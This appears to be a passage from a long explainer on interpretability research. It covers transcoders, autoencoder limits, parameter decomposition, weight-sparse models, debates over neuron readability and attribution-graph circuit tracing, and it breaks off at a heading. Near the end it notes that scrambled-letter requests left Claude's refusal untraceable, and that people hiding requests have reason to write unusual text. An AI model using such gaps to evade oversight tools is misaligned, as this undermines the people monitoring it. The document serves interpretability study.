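Each transcoder feature works like a simple neuron, reading from one direction and writing to another. For example, a single feature could read "Texas" and "capital" and write "Austin". Researchers can replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and follow the computation from feature to feature. The tracing method that found the route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku is based on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

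The drawback is that the features belong to the transcoder rather than to the original layer. The transcoder is trained to match the layer's output but not to compute it in the same way, and two quite different mechanisms can give the same output on nearly all ordinary text.

### What the dictionaries lose

Neither kind of dictionary reproduces the network exactly, and what is missing affects performance. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations in their model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. The reconstruction kept 79% of the improvement that the MLP layer provides when the autoencoder had 4,096 features, and up to 94.5% when it had 131,072.

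These percentages overstate how well the method works, because the last few points of prediction quality are the hardest to gain. A stricter measure is how much training computation an ordinary model needs to predict as well as the model containing the autoencoder. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that putting the 16-million-feature autoencoder into a single layer of GPT-4 made it predict only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation. The autoencoder apparently failed to reconstruct much of what separates a large model from a smaller one.

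Another difficulty is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for the word "the", but in one of Bricken and colleagues' larger ones, more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. Bricken and colleagues thought this feature splitting might reflect something real about the geometry of superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues regard it as a flaw, because in the extreme a dictionary could have a separate entry for every example in its training data, and it would then have memorised the data without finding anything that the network reuses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model, and nearly all the features were in use in both. If the network had a fixed stock of features, the larger dictionary should have left many unused.

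Feature absorption is harder to notice, and worse for anyone looking for intermediate steps. It results from the penalty on total strength. Suppose the network represents Texas by a direction $t$ and something specific to Dallas by a direction $d$, both of length 1 and at right angles. At the token "Dallas", the activation is $t + d$. A dictionary with separate entries for $t$ and $d$ needs a strength of 1 for each, for a total of 2. A dictionary whose Dallas entry points along $(t + d)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only that entry, at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second has a 29% lower penalty, so training favours it.

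The Texas entry then learns not to fire for Dallas, while still firing for Houston and other places in the state. A researcher who checked it on the Dallas prompt would see zero and might conclude that the network had not computed the state, although the direction $t$ was present at full strength. Examples where the entry does fire would not reveal the problem, because they would all be about Texas.

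### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition starts with a network's weights, whereas autoencoders and transcoders learn from its activations, which also depend on the data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, proposed the first version. It aimed to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. But each component was as large as the whole network, so storing many of them took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with much smaller pieces. The latest version, which Bushnaq and colleagues developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, is the first to decompose a full language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

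The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_c v_c^\top$ measures how far the input lies along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. This resembles a transcoder feature, but the pieces must add up to the real matrix, apart from a small remainder, $\Delta$.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. To choose among them, Bushnaq and colleagues train another network to give each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. They multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, run the model, and penalise any change in its output. This leaves a piece with importance 1 unchanged, while a piece with importance 0 can be shrunk by any amount or removed, and the output should hardly change. Another penalty keeps the importances low, so that as few pieces as possible count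 as necessary.

Requiring this for every combination is much stricter than testing only the removal of all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so both would count as irrelevant under the looser test, even though removing either one alone would change the output. The 2025 version guarded against such cases by choosing the multipliers at random. The Goodfire version also searches for the combination that damages the output most.

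The strict test should also prevent feature splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten narrow near-copies and marked only one as necessary on each input. The random multipliers would partly switch on the other nine, and the output would be too large and point the wrong way. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

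The main decomposition used an average of 205 pieces per token, about 2% of those in use. Many had recognisable roles, and they did not follow the usual divisions of a transformer. One pair of pieces made the model attend to recent tokens in several attention heads, so a researcher studying the heads one by one would have found several partial versions of the same mechanism. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions, as they intended, by editing its weights by hand.

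How much of the model these pieces account for depends on how one removes the rest. With all the pieces in place, the model predicts text as well as it did after 82% of its training. With only those that count as necessary, it predicts text as well as it did after 8% to 12%. The similarity to the 10% for GPT-4 means little, because the model Bushnaq and colleagues studied is tiny by comparison. They also note that they replaced the whole model, while the autoencoder replaced one layer.

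The guarantee about combinations is also only approximate. After a 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, the KL divergence between the model's original and new predictions was 0.8, where 0 means identical. After 160 steps, it was 25. The researchers do not think a decomposition should withstand every such search, but they acknowledge that theirs is not at all robust to long ones.

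### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained new networks that should need less untangling. They mainly limited the connections between neurons, rather than how many neurons fire, an approach Bricken and colleagues had given up on. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream is less able to mix concepts.

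The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quote-closing circuit described earlier has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

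Another circuit determines whether a list in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A later head tests whether the average is high enough for a list inside another list. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on very long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. Both the isolated circuit and the full model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

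Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models had smaller circuits and better predictions, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

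They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for quote type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. This approach had a weaker effect on another task.

But small circuits can mislead. Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reproduced the main finding on most of the tasks it tried, then ran the same search on a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". By choosing what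 to delete, the search had in effect built a new mechanism out of the model's parts. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training, and notes that replacing deleted activations with zero, instead of with averages as OpenAI did, may have made the problem worse. A commenter who works on parameter decomposition reported similar trouble there and recommended the same remedy as in training, which is to delete random or deliberately harmful combinations of parts so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient set of deletions.

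In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They deleted the weight, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs that might describe those places. To test a program, they restored the weight only in the places it picked out. To pass, this had to recover at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most a quarter. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a description that passed reliably. For a model trained on children's stories, 9.6% did in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense version. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description that passes the test.

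To avoid the cost of sparse training, OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do this by approximating each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist largely of zeros:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each unit between $A$ and $B$ then reads from a few places and writes to a few others. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and briefly retrained the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text as well as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45) and needed less than 1% as much text. It also produced usable circuits on all four test tasks. In the model trained from scratch, removing the circuit had almost no effect on two of these tasks, including the indirect-object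 task.

The circuits seem to be small because their connections are sparse. When Yan and colleagues split a matrix exactly, into units that each read from and write to nearly everything, they needed more connections to get the same behaviour. They also tried Goodfire's method on a single matrix of GPT-2 small, but it did not reproduce the model's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits. To learn what their own units mean, they examined six of the highest-ranked ones in a circuit for comparing numbers. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities.

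## Are single neurons readable after all?

Feature dictionaries, parameter decomposition and sparse retraining all replace a network's own neurons with something else, and each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. Researchers accepted these drawbacks because most neurons had looked unreadable in the audits of 2023. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic studied neurons again, this time in much larger models, and reported that most of them are readable. The neurons in these models also work differently from those in the audits, which affects what is needed to read one.

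### The two poles of a gated neuron

A simple ReLU neuron compares its input with one list of weights. A gated neuron uses two. Leaving out constants, Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give its activation as

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

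The neuron then adds $a \cdot v$ to the residual stream, with $v$ fixed as before. Swish is a smoothed ReLU that hardly changes large positive numbers and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron has much effect, and the sign of the up term controls whether it adds or subtracts $v$.

Suppose the gate term is 2 when the prompt asks for a capital and −4 when it does not, and the up term is 1 for Texas and −1 for Illinois. Let $v$ raise the logit of "Austin" and lower that of "Springfield". If the prompt asks for the capital of Texas, the activation is $1.76 \times 1 = 1.76$ and the neuron pushes towards "Austin". If it asks for the capital of Illinois, the activation is −1.76 and the same neuron pushes towards "Springfield". In a sentence about Texan barbecue, the gate's output is only −0.07, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

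Someone who collected only the highest activations would call this a neuron for the capital of Texas and miss Illinois. Researchers therefore judge the positive and negative activations separately, as the neuron's two poles. Neither pole is the main one. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{up}}$ and $v$ makes every positive activation negative but leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. An audit can miss a lot, as with the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Shone and Dunlap report that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-v$, and that an automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

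A gate slightly below zero also matters, because Swish has small negative values there, down to about −0.28. Multiplying these by a negative up term gives a positive activation. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reversed the sign of the negative values in a selected 2% of a model's neurons, just after the activation function. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, rose from 6.50 to 2,277. Setting the same neurons' positive values to zero did less damage. Some of the harm may come from feeding the network values it would never produce on such inputs, but the small negative values are clearly not negligible.

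Gerstner and Schütze also used the weights alone to compare the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes in 12 models. In the early and middle layers, neurons tend to add more of what they detect. For example, a neuron that detects "review" as a likely next word may strengthen that guess. Neurons in later layers tend more towards removing what they detect. The researchers suggest that the early neurons help recall facts by adding to what the model represents about a subject. Such neurons could plausibly add "Texas" to the representation of "Dallas", but comparing directions cannot show which concept a neuron adds.

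### Second thoughts about cats, cars and dogs

In October 2026, Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. He had helped produce much of that evidence by co-writing *Zoom In* and starting OpenAI's automated audit.

The best-known evidence against single neurons being readable was the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains that a program generating an image to excite a neuron will use any shortcut that raises the activation. The training photographs include many cats and dogs, so the program tends to add whiskers and fur that have little to do with the neuron's role. Cammarata's team instead made the program follow the way real photographs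 activate the network, and also looked at what lowers the neuron's value.

The neuron then seemed to detect a V shape. Fox faces and jets of flame activate it, as do cats and cars, while balls, wheels and other round things suppress it. A loose enough description can fit almost any set of pictures after the fact, so the flames are better evidence for a V detector than the foxes, which look a lot like cats. Olah and colleagues also found cat legs among the images that activate the neuron most, and these fit the description less obviously.

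*Zoom In* also described a car detector that fed a group of apparent dog detectors in the next stages of the network. Cammarata and Olah took this to be superposition, in which the network stores the car across the dog neurons so that later neurons can recover it. But Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, his team followed the signal, cut connections, and concluded that the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera. The signal then continues to the parts of the network that recognise cars and dogs. This was the only such circuit in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. The field has therefore lost its original example of superposition, though networks could still use it elsewhere.

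Almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer was easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that a single neuron responds to many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate neurons respond to different kinds in the large ones.

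If a shortage of neurons led to superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated features into the same neurons. 高 describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they were broader than the original ones. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

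However, this is probably a mild test of superposition. Overlapping directions are useful when features are rare, as in the five-feature example, but most photographs are full of curves. A layer that handled thousands of rare subjects would benefit more from giving them overlapping directions.

### Growing like a branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related, and then from that to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

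Unlike in superposition, a neuron's uses are grouped for reasons. In superposition, a network could combine its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers can learn almost nothing about the features from the combination it uses. If a neuron acquires its uses in small steps, researchers may be able to retrace them. Still, a later layer that receives the neuron's output may have to tell those uses apart, however they arose. "Diy" and "do it yourself" cause no trouble because they mean the same thing, but a word that merely contained "iy" might.

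Cammarata's team made preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, to see how common readable neurons are. They estimate that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's audit had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

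The gap between the two figures exaggerates how much the neurons differ. The new figure counts poles, each of which covers only part of what a neuron does. If 90% of poles respond to one thing and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles do so in only 81% of neurons. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

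Cammarata acknowledges this and cautions against relying too heavily on the number. In some cases the measuring tool made neurons seem less readable than they were. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because they came just before the word "boat", and the tool used only earlier text.

### What the descriptions can predict

The companion study by Tigges and colleagues, which appeared in November, was more systematic. They described three ways neurons could have proved useless for analysis. A neuron might have no identifiable role of its own, it might fire strongly on too many kinds of input for a short description to cover, or its descriptions might be too vague to predict when it fires.

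The model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, a router selects a few experts to run in addition to one shared expert that always runs. In a dense model such as Qwen3-32B, every neuron processes every token.

The first test removed weak activations. At each layer and token, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mainly on a minority of strong activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, although, as with autoencoders, a small drop in accuracy may matter more than it seems. Arora and colleagues had already found that a model's computation can be described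 about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

For the second test, Tigges and colleagues studied the purpose of a neuron's strong activations by tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". This avoids much of the argument about what counts as one concept, because inputs that look unrelated may activate the neuron through the same route and be used in the same way. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "tornado", perhaps because the two words end alike. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

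AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a description, a separate model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easier test than telling Colorado from Utah, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, and a description as vague as "American states" might work nearly as well as "Colorado".

Simulation is more demanding, because it requires a value for every token. The researchers first removed a neuron and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. They then put in activations that a model had estimated from the neuron's description. Where the neuron fires strongly, the estimated activations achieved 73% of the largest possible reduction in loss. The descriptions also helped in writing new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens,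 which would be hard to do with descriptions that only fitted old examples.

These results don't establish how well the descriptions work on unusual text, where people most need to know what a model is doing. In a reply four days later, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents the results were based on, and suggested trying nonsense, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The reply also proposes judging any explanation by whether it helps people predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

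### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap looked at the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream and translated it into words with a method called the J-lens. Most earlier audits had looked at what activates a neuron.

This changes what "polysemantic" means. The "John" neuron no longer counts, because it adds the same word for both of its subjects. A harmful polysemantic neuron would write two unrelated concepts together, so that later layers have to work out which one applies. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure does not rule out neurons that add one concept at their positive pole and an unrelated one at their negative pole, since these neurons never add both at once. The J-lens also describes a vector only by the words the vector makes more likely, so it can miss content that doesn't make any word more likely.

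Another objection is that a network changes how it represents a concept from layer to layer. If it did, a vector that meant "Texas" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20, and nobody could compare neurons in different layers without translating between the layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

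Their third finding is that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron is likely to hold "the capital of Texas is Austin". The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can read each neuron's contribution separately but has to combine them to recover the fact.

A network with readable neurons can still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Compression is more necessary in the stream, which has fewer numbers than a typical layer has neurons and must carry what all the layers write. She argues that overlap in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the overlap saved. She also points to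 Goodfire's parameter decomposition, in which fewer MLP components were in use than the model has neurons. If she is right, neurons can be fairly readable even though the directions they read from and write to overlap.

### Twenty-three models

Tigges and colleagues' sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

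Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needs about 20 times as many as the smallest does. The same happens in all four dense families.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
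| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Examining the 286,000 neurons for a single token would take more than three days at one second per neuron. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement has only about 200 neurons because it accounts for just the choice between "is" and "are", while the 286,000 neurons preserve nearly everything the model predicts.

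None of this contradicts Cammarata's 90%, since each of those neurons could have a single clear function. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels. The counts also depend on the rule for choosing neurons. Keeping the strongest activations in each layer is simple, but a weaker activation can have a larger effect if the neuron's output vector is long or later layers are sensitive to it. A better rule might need fewer neurons.

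The study also corrects the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched and did not count it. When it is counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss.

### How much the router does

A neuron in an expert may look clean only because the router limits the text that expert receives. If an expert receives only legal text, a neuron that fires on "court" will look like a neuron for courts of law, even though it might fire just as strongly on text about tennis courts.

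*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in experts are significantly less polysemantic than those in dense models, and describes the router as a filter that gives each expert a related set of tokens. inneratom-ai checked how much of this difference the sorting alone could explain. In two mixture-of-experts models, the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that puts similar vectors together, instead of using the router's groups. The neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models comes from how the tokens are sorted.

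This hardly matters for understanding that particular model, because the neuron never runs on tennis, so its response to tennis can't affect any answer. It matters a good deal for the claim that neurons in general are clean, because a dense model has no router to keep tennis inputs away from the neuron. But Qwen3-32B is dense, so routing cannot explain Cammarata's estimate, and he reports roughly similar results for both kinds of model.

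inneratom-ai also has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token the model is processing. Researchers disagree about what routers respond to. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites some studies that link routing to subject matter and others that link it to the token's identity.

### A list of parts

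The sharpest public criticism of Cammarata's essay was about how much readable neurons would help. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton's is about whole mechanisms and Cammarata's is about single units.

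Correctly labelling every neuron active on the Dallas prompt would not show whether the model used the output of the Texas neurons to produce "Austin". Even 200 labelled neurons form 19,900 pairs, any of which might be connected, and some of the connections run through attention heads, which have no neuron labels.

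## How is a chain of steps traced from question to answer?

Path patching can test the connections inside a network one at a time, but a large model has too many to test them all. Researchers instead estimate all the important connections on one prompt at once and draw them as an attribution graph, which shows how internal units raised or lowered others and, finally, the output. They then use interventions to check the parts of the graph that interest them.

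In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the version of this method that traced the steps from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They considered neurons too polysemantic to serve as graph nodes, so they used the features of a cross-layer transcoder instead.

### A stand-in for the MLP layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

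$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where the columns of $W^{k \to \ell}$ are the directions in which those features write at layer $\ell$. Training reduces the error at all layers together, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero.

This design makes the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same concept over several layers, and separate transcoders show each repetition as a new feature. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but may match the network's computation less closely. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then strengthened each other. The cross-layer graph leaves out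 this interaction, which may be part of how the model finds the answer.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Replacing all the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, and their best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. They excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, a graph of the replacement would often explain an answer that the original model did not give.

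### Fitting the stand-in to one prompt

The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each prompt. They run the original model and record, at every layer and token, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They add this difference back as a constant. It appears in the graph as an error node, which can influence other nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation.

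They also copy every head's attention pattern and the normalisation factors from the original run and hold them fixed. The normalisation factors are the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original. Because this match is built in, it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but can be inaccurate elsewhere.

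The point of freezing attention and normalisation is to make the connections between features linear. Everything between the output of one feature and the input of another is now addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on the target per unit of activation. This weight adds up all the routes through the residual stream and the attention heads that do not pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for the whole of it, although some of those edges may come from error nodes.

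### A graph with three nodes

Suppose a graph contains only a "Texas" feature, a "say Austin" feature, and the logit of "Austin", which the "say Austin" feature raises. The "Texas" feature has an activation of 2. The "say Austin" feature has an activation of zero when its input is below a threshold of 2, and an activation equal to its input when the input is above that threshold.

| From | To | Activation × weight | Edge |
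|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | say Austin | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| Texas | logit of "Austin" | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |
| say Austin | logit of "Austin" | 3 × 2 | 6 |

"Say Austin" receives 3, which is above its threshold, so its activation is 3. The logit is 7, of which 6 comes through "say Austin" and 1 comes directly from "Texas".

Halving the activation of "Texas" lowers the logit to 0.5, because "say Austin" then receives only 1.5, which is below its threshold, and switches off. If everything had stayed linear, the logit would have halved to 3.5. The edges therefore do not always predict what an intervention will do, even though they describe the original run exactly.

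Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so the researchers prune them. They first estimate how much each node influences the output, directly and through other nodes. To do this they take the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix $A$, the total influence of every node on every other is

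$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A$ covers direct edges, $A^2$ covers paths of two edges, and so on. In the example, the logit gets 1/7 of its input from "Texas" and 6/7 from "say Austin", which gets all of its own input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" is therefore 1/7 + 6/7 = 1.

Suppose instead that the transcoder had captured less of the MLP's output, and that an error node supplied 1 of the 3 units going into "say Austin". The influence of "Texas" would then be 1/7 + (6/7 × 2/3) = 5/7. The other 2/7, or about 29% of the influence on the answer, would come from the error node and be unexplained.

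Ameisen and colleagues measure this in real graphs. In one that they give as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be followed all the way back to the words of the prompt. They also report a more lenient score, which gives credit for the explained inputs of each node even if the path behind them later runs into an error. The same graph scored 80%. (They call this "completeness", but it has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit, and higher is better.)

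By default, pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence, which leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. On one prompt about an acronym, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 lowered the lenient score from 0.87 to 0.70.

A person then has to sort the remaining features into groups, called supernodes, because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A group labelled "say during" would have to combine several features, and choosing them is partly a matter of judgement.

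### Dallas in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew for the Dallas question, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features called "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". Both also raise that logit directly.

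The shortcut is a set of positive edges from the "Dallas" features to "Austin" that don't pass through "Texas". The graph also includes a late feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" where "Austin" is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues found similar features in other graphs and suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence.

The researchers fixed the groups and their labels, then tested the graph by inhibiting one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. If the model had only memorised the sentence with its ending, inhibition would not have weakened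 the state and the request for a capital separately.

For the swap that produced "Sacramento", the researchers first traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then activated the California features from that graph on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the Texas features. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but some of these swaps needed much stronger activations, perhaps because the features fit less naturally into a circuit for state capitals.

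These tests are somewhat weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Texas" almost guarantees that inhibiting "Dallas" will weaken "Texas". Effects further along the chain are more informative, especially the change in the model's answer. The researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation because setting them to zero did not change the answer enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

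In a broader check on 20 prompts, they also ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Predictions became less reliable farther from an intervention. One layer after it, the local replacement model and the original had changed in similar directions, but their differences grew considerably over later layers.

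### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas one. Some of the failures came from error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not find where the refusal began. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this, and people who want to hide a request have good reason to write unusual text.

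Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure, because the graph does not show why the heads attended to one word rather than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows where the word came from but not why the heads attended to it. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but does not show how the model found the right option.

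Each graph also explains only one token after one prompt, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens would need a hundred graphs, and a graph for a prompt about Dallas may not apply to one about Denver. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold on every prompt by calculating the weights between features directly. But millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active together. For example, a feature that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games.

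They could filter out many of these by favouring pairs that are often active together, but this misses cases in which one feature matters because it keeps another switched off. Ordinary attribution graphs also miss these cases, since they include only active features.

Reading a graph also takes skill and time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, someone with practice can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though testing that understanding can take longer.

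### Tracing the neurons themselves

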